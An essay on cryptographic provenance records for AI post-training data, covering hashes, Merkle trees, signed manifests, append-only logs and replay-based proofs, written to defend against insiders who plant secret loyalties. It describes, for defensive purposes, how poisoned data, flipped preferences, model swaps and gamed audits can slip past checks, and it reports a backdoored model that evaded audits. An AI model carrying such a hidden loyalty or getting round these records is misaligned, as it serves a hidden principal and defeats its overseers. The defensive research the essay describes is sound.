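# Cryptographic commitments and provenance records for AI post-training data

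## The problem of unrecorded training data, and the tools for recording it

AI companies train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the public internet. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on examples, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning. It uses far less data but shapes much of the model's behaviour: how it talks, what it refuses, and whose instructions it follows. A provenance record for post-training describes what went into it, where that material came from, who approved it, and which version of the model came out. A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes the contents of such a record without revealing them, so that later substitutions can be detected. Researchers have proposed tamper-proof records of this kind because ordinary company files might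 never reveal one form of sabotage.

Suppose an employee of an AI company has write access to the folder of fine-tuning examples. The employee adds several thousand conversations in which the model serves one person's interests, then deletes those conversations after the training run finishes. They are now off-record data, meaning data that changed the model's weights but does not appear in the training record. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives much the same example, in which a lab employee tampers with post-training data to make the model loyal to themselves.

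According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a state or a corporation, and the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* also lists an executive at an AI company. A loyalty may activate only when the model sees a particular password, or the model may constantly look for opportunities to act on it. Loyalties also differ in how much freedom the model has to choose what it does for its principal.

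Fine-tuning alone is enough to give a model a narrow secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-Instruct on 60,237 synthetic conversations. The trained models encouraged users towards extreme, harmful acts when the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. They did so in about 70% of new test conversations of that type, and in at most 1% when the politician was somebody else. In everyday conversations, they behaved almost exactly like the original models. Auditors who could only talk to the models and did not know the politician's name found nothing with any of five fixed questioning techniques. When they knew the name, the best technique worked 17% of the time on the model where it did best.

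These models are small, the largest having 32 billion parameters, and the research agenda leaves open whether current methods can produce the broader kind of loyalty. The result still matters for record-keeping, because if an auditor can learn so little from the finished model, the training data may be the best evidence available, provided it still exists.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude in *AI Integrity* that poisoning post-training data generally takes inside access, because most of that data comes from private sources. An insider can also study the company's data filters before choosing what to add. They rate insiders as moderately likely attackers, less likely than nation-states, but note that a foreign intelligence service may recruit an insider. Engineers with hands-on access to training are obvious suspects, as are executives, who can often override security controls, pass off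 unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review.

Records are hardest to design for cases where the chief executive is the suspect, because the security staff who would investigate report to that executive. A log is also poor evidence if the suspect can order someone to edit it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) therefore recommends tamper-proof tracking of all training data, along with audits of the finished model and controls against swapping it for another.

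### What enters a model during post-training

Pipelines differ between companies, and their stages repeat and overlap, but they usually start with example data, which pairs prompts with the responses the developer wants. Training shifts the model towards responses like these, so inserting examples here is the most direct way to teach a behaviour or tie it to a condition. The harmful examples may not stand out. Some conversations in Lamerton and Roger's dataset show the model refusing and would look like ordinary safety data on their own, so a record that kept only suspicious-looking files would miss them.

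The next stage uses preference data, which consists of two or more responses to the same prompt and a judgement about which is better, made by a paid rater, a user or another model. Somebody who adds or reverses judgements changes what the model learns to treat as good. Reversing a judgement may change only one character in a file of millions, so the record has to make changes to the judgements as easy to detect as changes to the texts. Banerjee and Aarne warn that outside attackers could also influence a model through the thumbs-up ratings that companies collect from users.

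Developers often use the preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs to steer reinforcement learning. The effects of tampering with the preferences spread because the reward model influences every output it scores. An auditor could read every prompt in the final run and find nothing wrong, because the fault would be in the data used earlier to train the reward model. The research agenda cites a related result by Bowers and colleagues (2026), who used a handful of poisoned fine-tuning examples to put a backdoor into a safety classifier, a model that screens conversations for harmful content. The classifier lost so little robustness that testers could miss the change. Expecting the same of a reward model is an extrapolation, though the two kinds of model do similar work.

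In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks inside environments, such as a code repository with a set of tests or a simulated office, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a reward model, another language model or an ordinary program. Somebody who altered it could make favouritism score slightly higher than impartial work. Much of the training data at this stage is the model's own attempts, which do not exist until the run is under way, so there is no finished dataset to commit to in advance. A company can commit to the code of the environments and graders before the run, but it has to commit to the transcripts as the run produces them.

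A training run's configuration specifies which files to read, in what proportions and how many times, as well as the learning rate and random seed. It is easy to overlook because it contains no training data. An edit to it can drop a safety dataset, multiply the influence of a small file or point the run at a different folder. Two runs with the same data files but different configurations can therefore produce quite different models.

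The last inputs to record are checkpoints, the saved copies of the model's weights that are passed from one stage to the next. Replacing a checkpoint makes everything recorded before it irrelevant. Banerjee and Aarne call this a model swap, and they propose signing each checkpoint and verifying its origin at every stage. They add that verification is much harder in the middle of a run, because the weights change too often to provide a stable copy for comparison. A manifest brings these inputs together in a signed list of everything that entered one training stage.

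### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a different one. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash should be infeasible, as brute force would take about 2^128 attempts. Someone who has kept only the hash can therefore check years later whether a file is the original.

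A cryptographic commitment is used between parties who do not trust each other. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which an algorithm takes a message *m* and a random value and returns a commitment. To open the commitment, its maker reveals both inputs so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The scheme must be hiding, which means the commitment leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, which means its maker cannot feasibly open it to a different message.

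A bare hash is binding, but it hides badly when the contents are easy to guess. Take a file that records one preference judgement, either "A is better" or "B is better". Anybody who sees its hash can hash both sentences and find the match. The cure is to mix in a long random number, *r*:

commitment = SHA-256(*r* ‖ *m*)

An AI company could commit to its fine-tuning data by publishing a SHA-256 hash of the data combined with a secret random number. The hash wouldn't reveal the data to competitors, and an outsider without the random number couldn't check a guess against it. Months later, the company could give an auditor the data and the number to check against the hash. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for measuring what training data is worth, also builds its commitments from SHA-256 and a random number.

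Commitments also reduce what the employee in the earlier example gains by deleting files. If the company committed to the fine-tuning folder after the employee added the conversations and before training began, the commitment survives the deletion, but nobody can open it without the missing files. The auditor cannot reconstruct the conversations from the 32-byte commitment, but learns that the company trained on something it can no longer produce, and can ask why.

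### Merkle trees

A company could hash a whole dataset as one long file. Checking a single conversation would then mean handing over all the others. A Merkle tree avoids this: hash every file, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash remains, the root. With four files whose hashes are h1 to h4, the calculation is

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

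If somebody changes one word in the third file, h3 changes, and so do h34, which depends on h3, and the root. h1, h2, h4 and h12 stay the same. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes the same effect, from a modified record up through every level to the top.

In a tree of 1,048,576 (2^20) files, a realistic number, the root lies 20 levels above the files because pairing halves the number of hashes at each level. To prove that a particular file is in the tree, the company sends the auditor the file and the neighbouring hash at each of the 20 levels. The auditor hashes the file, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this up to the root. If the final value equals the published root, the file was in the set. The inclusion proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of every file's hash would take about 33.5 million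 bytes. Doubling the number of files adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

Changing one file in this tree changes 21 of its 2,097,151 hashes: the file's own and the 20 above it, including the root. A cheat could keep the old root only by finding two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along that path. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, adds one prefix to files and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair from inside the tree as a file.

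*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) applies the method to an audio dataset. Each bottom-level hash covers a sample's identifier, label and files, so changing one label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it does not match. The paper also has every stage of the pipeline sign its output before the next stage uses it. Each stage needs its own record because developers filter and reformat data many times between collection and training, and a hash of the raw file does not match the processed version.

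An inclusion proof shows that a file is among the million committed files, but it cannot show that the training run used no others.

### Signatures, timestamps and append-only logs

A root does not identify its source, so a signer adds a digital signature. The signer has a private key, everybody else has the matching public key, and only the private key can produce a signature that passes the public key's check. One signature on the root covers all the files beneath it. The signature shows only that somebody used the private key, so it matters who holds that key.

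Signatures are also the part of a long-lived record most vulnerable to advances in mathematics. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which algorithms were affected. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute, NIST, which rest on different mathematics. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) had already set out how to move from quantum-vulnerable signatures to the newer ones. Since a training record may need to be verified years later, a company that starts one now has little reason to sign it with the older algorithms. The record's hashes are probably safer than its signatures, because one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes is built entirely from hash computations,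 and a weakness that does not affect that scheme presumably does not affect the hash functions it uses.

A manifest also needs a verifiable date, because somebody could write an innocent-looking one after the fact. Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* describes a short certificate that lets anyone verify that a document existed in exactly its present form at the stated time. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explain that an owner can show a document existed before some moment by causing an observable event that depends on it, such as publishing its hash, and can show it was created after some moment by including something nobody could have predicted before then. They then used trees so that a single publicized event could cover far more documents.

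The simplest arrangement is a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs the manifest's hash together with the time. This shows that the manifest existed by then, so a timestamp from the day before a post-training run shows that the manifest was not written afterward to suit the results. It also gives some protection if the signature algorithm is later broken. A forger could then sign a false manifest in the company's name, but outsiders would not have received its hash years earlier.

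A training programme produces many manifests over months, and an append-only log keeps them in order. The log's keeper can add entries but cannot alter or remove old ones without detection. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed such a log for an untrusted keeper, such as an insider with high-level access who might subvert the logging system. The keeper must prove on request that a given entry is still in the log and that today's log extends yesterday's. Proving that one event was in a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data with the older method, a simple chain of hashes, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

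A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown, and Laurie and colleagues work through a small case. Suppose the log held four entries on Monday, with root *k*, and seven by Friday. Friday's root is the hash of *k* joined to *l*, where *l* covers the three new entries. As proof, the keeper sends the auditor only *l*. The auditor, who recorded *k* on Monday, joins the two, hashes them and compares the result with Friday's root. If the keeper had changed any of the first four entries, the result would not match unless the keeper found a replacement for *l* that hid the change, which would require breaking the hash function. A proof from three entries to seven takes four hashes instead of one, and a log of 1,048,576 entries never needs more than 21.

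Crosby and Wallach stress that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines, and their design assumes at least one auditor whom the log's keeper cannot corrupt. Auditors also have to compare the versions they have seen, since a dishonest keeper could present a split view by showing different versions to different people.

### Unaltered, complete, harmless

When a company says its training record has been verified, it could mean that nobody has altered the record since publication, that the record contains everything that changed the model, or that the data in it is harmless. Hashing alone can show only that the record is unaltered. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* says that its own hashes and Merkle trees establish the record's integrity but do not prove that the training was done correctly.

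Record integrity is still worth having because it stops an employee who slipped conversations into the fine-tuning folder from later altering the record to hide them. The employee must either let the conversations enter the record, where someone may read them, or keep them out of it from the start.

Leaving a file out of the record is a failure of completeness, and a hash cannot reveal it, since nobody hashed the file. Crosby and Wallach list unlogged activity among the things an insider may attempt, but their guarantees apply only once an event has been correctly logged. For website certificates, Laurie and colleagues intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs, which would make an unlogged certificate useless to its owner. Training has no equivalent check, and an unlogged conversation changes the weights just as much as a logged one. A company could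 refuse to release any model that lacks a manifest, but a manifest with one file missing would satisfy that rule. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes between establishing which datasets were eligible for a run, which provenance can do, and showing which batches actually went into the updates, which takes a separate proof.

A training record can be complete and unaltered and still list poisoned data. Luck and colleagues demonstrated an attack in which a company designs its training data to fit an auditor's test, commits to the data and the model, trains honestly, and passes a cryptographic audit. One of their models was more than 99% accurate on the auditor's dataset but less than 30% accurate on fresh samples from the same distribution. Six of the nine published certification schemes they examined were at least partly vulnerable. These schemes certify properties such as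 accuracy and fairness, so the result does not measure how well a secret loyalty would survive an audit, but it does show that every commitment can open correctly while the model does something the auditor would never have approved. Hashes can confirm that an auditor has the right files, but to judge whether the recorded data is harmless, someone has to examine the data and the model it produced.

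## The case for recording every post-training input

An AI company has only one chance to record how it trained a model, though it can audit the finished model at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, compare this with ordinary software, where a developer who loses a build log can in principle rebuild the program and get another. Repeating a training run normally produces different weights, because processors schedule and round their arithmetic slightly differently each time and the differences compound over millions of updates. A record made during training is therefore the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from.

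A company has reason to record everything and work out later what matters, because an insider's poisoned file may get past this year's filters. If the file is in a record that nobody can alter, a better filter may find it next year, and investigators can then list every model that trained on it. The record can also help auditors decide what to look for. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, auditors found nothing unless they already knew the politician's name, and the training conversations would have been an obvious place to look for that name.

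Insiders sometimes interfere with training. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) cites October 2024 reports that ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, had fired an intern for interfering with model training.

### Plans A, B and C

In a January 2026 Forethought note on data poisoning, Tom Davidson describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, the only thing a company does reliably is audit its finished models. Plan B also stops anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. Plan A adds tamper-proof tracking of all the data that goes into training.

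Davidson thinks defenders have a strong advantage under Plan A. The company can filter the data before training, keep all of it, and use it to guide audits afterwards, so an attacker has to get poisoned data past people who can read it. Under Plan B, the auditors have only the model. If the loyalty activates on a password, the attacker can choose any string, and the auditors must guess it or find a trace of it in the weights.

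Davidson expects Plan B to be insufficient, and would use it only while a company builds Plan A. The help he suggests giving Plan B's defenders in experiments shows that he thinks they start far behind. Researchers might tell them the attacker's hidden goal, let them retrain the model after the attacker has finished, or count it as a win if they only stop the model from doing harm in use. He did think that auditors who could only talk to a model would probably catch a secret loyalty in early 2026 models, but Lamerton and Roger's results are less encouraging, at least for narrow loyalties.

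Davidson suspected that the leading companies were then at Plan C. This is an informed guess, as he cites no survey of their practices, though Banerjee and Aarne also describe the defences they reviewed as significantly underdeveloped. Plan C worries him because swapping a model is probably easier than poisoning one. An insider could openly fine-tune a copy to be loyal, never submit it to an audit, and replace the audited model with it. A data record alone would not reveal this, since the official model's record would still be perfect. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to regularly compare the hashes of the models they are serving with those of the approved models, and to require several people to authorise each deployment.

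Davidson's view that Plan A has an advantage is also a judgement, made in what he calls a rough research note. He proposes to test it with a contest. One team sets up good filters and audits and leaves them fixed while another team tries to poison the model. If the attackers fail, they are then also allowed to insert large amounts of data at any point, practise against the defences, or inspect the weights halfway through training. Once an attack works, the defenders improve their methods against it. Davidson thought it more likely than not that companies would have Plan A in place by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI could do much of the engineering. He thought Plan B was more likely if superhuman AI came within a few years.

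### What Banerjee and Aarne would record

Banerjee and Aarne's proposals describe what Plan A would involve day to day. Companies would store training data on write-once systems, keep copies in several locations and re-hash them periodically. Changing a dataset would require approval from more than one person. An employee acting alone could then neither add several thousand conversations to the fine-tuning folder nor delete them afterwards.

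A company would also log every filter and transformation applied to the raw data before training. If someone later discovers poisoned data, investigators can use the log to find the step that introduced it. The filters need the same protection as the data, because an insider who replaces a good filter with a poor one can let harmful examples through without altering a dataset. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring approval from several people for filters too, and regularly testing them with known malicious samples.

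Proponents also want the record to name the model that generated each synthetic sample. The reason is subliminal learning, in which a model with some trait generates harmless-looking data unrelated to the trait, and a second model acquires the trait by training on that data. A reviewer would learn little from reading the samples, but knowing which model wrote them would help, because the effect works only when both models derive from the same base model. If a company discovers that an old checkpoint had a secret loyalty, it can use the record to find every sample that checkpoint wrote and every later model that trained on one.

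Banerjee and Aarne propose signed checkpoints that would include their data sources, settings and evaluation results. Data from outside vendors is harder to verify, and they call for research into how a vendor could prove that nobody had tampered with it. They also concede that many of these measures would slow researchers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them.

### Methods from software supply chains

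Much of this already exists for ordinary software. People who download a program cannot see which source code and libraries went into it, so the build system can issue a signed build statement. SLSA, a standard for such statements, has fields for the finished file, the build type, settings, dependencies and the system that ran the build. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this to AI, where training data roughly corresponds to a program's dependencies, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the model to the finished program.

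The parallel is weakest for the list of dependencies. According to *package v1*, documentation for code that handles these statements, the list is complete only on a "best effort" basis, at least through the standard's third level. A company checking its programs for outdated libraries can tolerate an occasional omission, but in a search for secret loyalties, the missing file may be the one that introduced them.

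In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) adapt build statements to language models. Each statement records the datasets and how the run samples from them, the training code, the software environment, the optimiser settings and random seeds, the type of processor, the start and end times, and hashes of the logs and outputs. An automatic gate checks the statement before a model enters training or deployment, then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, and they accept that such a gate could miss a subtle backdoor.

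Model signing covers less but is further along. Meiklejohn and colleagues built their signing system on Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account, and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash with the key, sends the signature to a public append-only log, and never needs the key again. Users can check the signature and its place in the log, and publishers can watch the log for signatures they did not make. Signing a 14-gigabyte model took 1.4 seconds. Signing the largest model they tried, which was 2,276 gigabytes, took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent hashing.

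The signature covers the finished weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues stress that it gives users no information about how the publisher made them. Sigstore's default signature algorithm is also vulnerable to quantum attacks.

For the data, Meiklejohn and colleagues separately propose a Merkle tree that can prove a file's absence as well as its presence. Every possible file has one position in the tree, determined by its contents and a secret key, so proving that the position is empty proves that the file is absent. If investigators found a poisoned file on a former employee's laptop, the company could show them whether that file was in the committed dataset without revealing any other file. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and each proof took microseconds. However, both kinds of proof cover only the files the company committed to.

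*Datasig*, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, measures how similar two datasets are without needing the data itself. It hashes every item and condenses the hashes into a fingerprint of 400 values. The proportion of values that two fingerprints share is an estimate of the proportion of items that the datasets share. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the tool estimated the overlap between the full training set and half of it at 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%.

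A fingerprint's error of a few percentage points is acceptable for telling whether two models learned from the same source, but it can hide a small insertion. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor into models of up to 13 billion parameters. If somebody added 250 items to a dataset of a million, there would be about a 90% chance that all 400 values in the fingerprint stayed the same. A Merkle root would change every time, so a manifest needs the root even if it also includes a fingerprint.

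*Atlas*, by the Intel researchers Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), tries to cover the whole pipeline. It hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage and runs the stage inside a protected part of the processor. A key held there signs an attestation, a statement of what code ran on what inputs. Each attestation contains the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, which lets an auditor trace a model back to its data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) likewise argues that tools must link the stages as well as work within each one. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training in two small fine-tuning projects. It did not yet fully cover the specialised AI chips that large models need, or training spread across many machines.

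All these methods rely on the signer. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a backdoored checkpoint with a valid chain of attestations. In their view, build statements move the need for trust from the file to the system that attests to it.

### A worked manifest

At least one large post-training project already keeps manifests. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes how the team connects the training, conversion, deployment and evaluation of models from the DeepSeek-V4 family, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Each link has a confidence label. The highest means that a stage read the previous stage's manifest directly, a lower one means that file paths match, and "missing" means that nothing connects the stages. The team wanted to trace benchmark scores to the right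 weights, not to catch insiders. A matching path shows where a run loaded its checkpoint from, but somebody could have replaced the file there. The team can also register old runs after the fact. A manifest meant as evidence needs hashes and an entry in the log before the run begins.

Suppose a company gives a small customer-service model one 500-step round of reinforcement learning. At each step, the model makes four attempts at each of 32 customer requests and trains on 16 example answers. The hashes in this manifest are invented and shortened.

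| Item | Entry in the manifest | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Run | RL-07, 500 steps | Before |
| Parent checkpoint | Output of run SFT-06, hash 3fa1… | Before |
| Dataset 1 | 8,000 customer requests by staff writers, each used twice; raw root 0d9e…, root after filter 3.2: 71bc… | Before |
| Dataset 2 | 5,000 example answers from a contractor, each used once; root c208… | Before |
| Dataset 3 | 3,000 synthetic answers, each used once; generated by SFT-05, hash a41d…; root 5e77… | Before |
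| Reward model | RM-04, hash e930…, with its own manifest | Before |
| Grader code | Format and policy checks, hash 18f6… | Before |
| Training code and software | Code hash 44ab…, system image hash d05c… | Before |
| Configuration | Batch sizes, learning rate and data proportions, hash 6b52… | Before |
| Random seeds | Data order 1184, text sampling 5521 | Before |
| Approvers | Datasets: data lead and security engineer. Run: training lead and safety lead | Before |
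| Transcripts | 64,000 attempts with scores, root f1c3… | After |
| Step log | 500 entries, final weights b7e4… | After |
| Output checkpoint | RL-07, hash b7e4…, signed by the training system and the security engineer | After |

An auditor first checks the signatures and confirms that the first eleven rows entered the log before the run started. The auditor then checks that the parent's hash matches the output in SFT-06's manifest and that each dataset reproduces its root. Filtering gives the same result every time, so rerunning filter 3.2 on the raw requests should produce 71bc… exactly. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend checking every repeatable step this way, which leaves only the training itself to be taken on trust. The auditor also has to trace RM-04 back to its preference data, and SFT-05, which wrote the synthetic answers, back to its own manifest.

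The quantities should also agree. At 32 requests per step, 500 steps make 16,000 uses, which is 8,000 requests used twice each. Four attempts per use produce 64,000 transcripts. At 16 example answers per step, the run uses 8,000, which is the combined size of datasets 2 and 3. Finally, the output checkpoint must match the last weights in the step log, and the model customers use must match the output checkpoint.

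Now suppose all the files match the manifest, but the step log ends with weights 90cd… while the output checkpoint is b7e4…. Something changed the model after step 500. The optimiser, the part of the training program that updates the weights, keeps a count of its updates, and the count in the checkpoint is 525. The storage system's log shows that the job read a fourth file, whose hash matches no dataset in the manifest. It contains 400 example answers, exactly enough for the 25 extra steps at 16 examples each.

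The auditor cannot tell whether somebody rushed in a harmless correction or planted a loyalty in the model. The company should quarantine the checkpoint until it has produced and reviewed the file, or go back to the weights at step 500 and continue training from there. The auditor found the gap by comparing the manifest with the optimiser's count and the storage log. If the person who left out the file had also controlled the count and the log, all three might have matched.

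### Why reinforcement learning needs more fields

The model writes its 64,000 transcripts during the run, and what it writes at step 300 depends on its current weights, which depend on the scores at every earlier step. Each entry in the step log therefore needs to include the requests used, the weights that made the attempts, the sampling settings, a Merkle root of the transcripts, their scores, the version of the grader and the updated weights. If the grader is a language model, the entry also needs to include its instructions. When the model uses tools, the transcripts have to include what the tools returned, such as a web page or a test result, because anyone who can alter that text can influence the training.

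*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* has a ledger that could serve as the basis for such a log. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the trainer records the batch's document identifiers, some test results and a commitment to the new weights. A chain of hashes joins the entries:

h_t = SHA-256(h_(t−1) ‖ entry_t)

If somebody changes a score at step 212, h_212 and every later value up to h_500 change too. The company would need to publish some of these values during the run. Otherwise it could rewrite the entries afterwards and calculate a new chain. The identifiers should also be hashes of the documents, so that changing a document changes its identifier.

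Davidson is particularly wary of data generated partway through training. An attacker who could inspect the half-trained model might use it to design innocent-looking examples that push the weights in a chosen direction. He suggests that companies add such data only after tracking and vetting its origin. Subliminal learning adds to the concern because it works best when a model trains on its own outputs, which happens constantly in reinforcement learning.

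If the record names the weights that generated each transcript, an auditor can look for text that somebody inserted from elsewhere. Those weights should assign a reasonably high probability to text they generated, so a transcript to which they assign a very low probability would deserve a closer look. A replay check would test more, by re-running selected training steps to see whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded weights.

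Banerjee and Aarne's fullest version would save the weights, gradients and optimiser state at every step, which they expect to create major storage bottlenecks. Even hashing the weights at every step may be too slow for a large model. At the speeds Meiklejohn and colleagues measured, 500 hashes would take about seven minutes for their smallest model and eleven days for their largest, which was far too big for their machine's memory. A company could log the transcripts and scores at every step but hash the weights only every 50 steps. An auditor who found a mismatch could then narrow the fault to a span of 50 steps.

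## The case for re-running parts of the training

In the worked manifest, the auditor could only compare the company's records with each other, and somebody who controlled all of them could have made them agree. A replay check tests the records against a fresh calculation. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint, feeds in the batches and settings listed in the manifest, runs the training program for a number of steps, and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. If somebody trained on an unlisted file during those steps, the recorded inputs should lead to different weights. On this view, a signed list of inputs proves little until someone has made the comparison, because the signature shows only who vouched for the list. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) apply the same argument to open-source models in *OPEN-1B*. Even if a developer publishes the weights, data and recipe, undisclosed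 data or a backdoor could go undetected if nobody can reproduce those exact weights from the recipe.

Two practical problems have shaped the research. Repeating a whole run takes about as much compute as the original, and the same inputs don't normally produce exactly the same weights.

### Proof-of-learning

The idea began as a way to settle ownership disputes. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a developer to be able to show that it had trained a model and not stolen it. They also wanted a company that hires outside machines to be able to check that the machines did the work. The trainer saves the weights every *k* steps and records which data items went into each batch, a hash of those items, and the settings. The verifier loads the weights from step *t*, trains for *k* steps on the recorded items, and accepts the result if

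distance(W′, W) ≤ δ

where W′ is the verifier's result, W is the recorded checkpoint and δ is an allowance for differences between machines. To save computation, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the theory that a forger has to make unusually big jumps.

One of their rules, particularly important for post-training, requires any existing weights that a run starts from to have their own proof, and so on back to a random start. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present an accurate record of only those steps.

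The noise allowance and the rule for choosing updates were both weak points. Zhang and colleagues published the first attack, but Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that it worked only against lax settings, such as a verifier who accepted a 10% difference after 100 steps. Checking shorter stretches defeated it. Fang and colleagues then built attacks that worked across settings and needed much less computation. These attacks worked because a verifier who tolerates noise must also accept some false updates, and because a forger who knows the selection rule can influence which updates the verifier checks. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how noise affects training. To address these weaknesses, later designs choose the checks at random after the trainer has committed to the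 record, and aim to remove the noise.

Proof-of-learning also assumes an attacker who wants to save money, because its definition of forgery covers only attempts that take less computation than honest training. An insider planting a secret loyalty can use the company's processors and has no particular reason to limit computation.

### Proof-of-training-data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a proof-of-training-data protocol meant to hold against any attacker with a feasible amount of computation, even one who uses more of it on the forgery than on training the model. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing all the training data and its order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training, so the trainer has to trust the verifier with its secrets.

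Re-running a segment is still the deciding test, but it is too expensive to use everywhere, so Choi and colleagues looked for cheaper tests to run on every segment. Their main one relies on the fact that a model briefly memorises what it has just read. For an item *d* and weights W, they define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 2.9 on *d*, the score is 0.3. On average, scores peaked at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an item, then faded. By sampling 1% of the items in each segment, a verifier can see whether the peaks fall where the transcript puts them. In experiments on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, this exposed checkpoints that the trainer had invented or spliced in from another run. It could also estimate how much of the declared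 data the trainer had skipped. The new tests cost about 1.3% as much as the original training.

The test struggles to detect added data because the verifier can score only the items it knows about. If a trainer uses all the declared data and 400 undeclared examples as well, the declared items still show their peaks. Choi and colleagues simulated this by adding to a single segment either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data from a collection of computer code. The memorisation test detected neither addition, but the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and re-running it exposed the difference. However, they expected a modest addition within a few segments to escape detection, and they acknowledge that the protocol cannot yet detect inserted backdoors, which are the additions that matter most in a search for secret loyalties.

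They had more success against a trainer who works backwards, looking for an innocent dataset that would have led to the same weights. Their protocol sets the order of the data with a random seed calculated from the data itself:

seed = H(H(d1) ‖ H(d2) ‖ … ‖ H(dn) ‖ r)

Here *r* is a random number that the trainer picks. Changing one character in one item reshuffles the whole dataset, so the trainer cannot tailor an item to its place in the order. A fine-tuning pipeline could adopt this rule by adding some hashing. Reinforcement learning cannot use the rule in this form because most of its data does not exist when the run begins, and Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol.

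### Checking the last layers

If the auditor checks a run only at the end, a compromised model is discovered only after its training has been paid for. In Proof-of-Training-Steps, which Seddik, Souihi and colleagues describe in *Pots* (2025), the auditor checks each step as soon as the trainer has taken it. To save time, the auditor freezes most of the model and recalculates only the last layers, starting with the one that turns the model's internal state into predictions of the next token. If the result differs too much from the trainer's version of those layers, the auditor rejects the step. Repeated honest runs show how much difference to expect from noise.

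Tests of this check covered four small models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One attack taught a model to refuse harmless requests that contained a trigger. When 10% of the examples in a batch were poisoned, the trigger worked between 16% and 56% of the time, depending on the model. At 25%, it worked between 69% and 88% of the time. Checking the final layer alone showed a clear shift from 10% poisoning upwards in most of the models, but only from 50% in Llama-3.2-1B. Including a few more layers in the check helped. The check was up to three times faster than the training step, and it also detected when a trainer reported one step but secretly took up to three more.

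Seddik and colleagues did not test batches with only one poisoned example in a hundred. A smaller share of poison should change the weights less, and at some point the change falls within the noise allowance. They also have not tried the method on reinforcement learning. The auditor must have the same hardware as the trainer, and the method does not suit LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the final layer unchanged. An auditor would also want to re-run the whole model at some steps, since recalculating the last layers cannot verify the others.

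### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes the most developed system of this kind. A recording program runs alongside the training program and writes a signed record of every update. An outside verifier can check the records later for much less than the cost of training. Liu and Sharma built the system because machine-learning researchers can no longer afford to reproduce each other's results. They also run a public leaderboard for verified training runs.

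For each update, the recorder writes down:

- a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's state and hashes of the data batch, all from before the update;
- a new sketch of the weights and a new hash of the optimiser's state from after it;
- a random number calculated from a hash of the records so far, which decides whether to replay the step;
- the result of the replay, if there is one.

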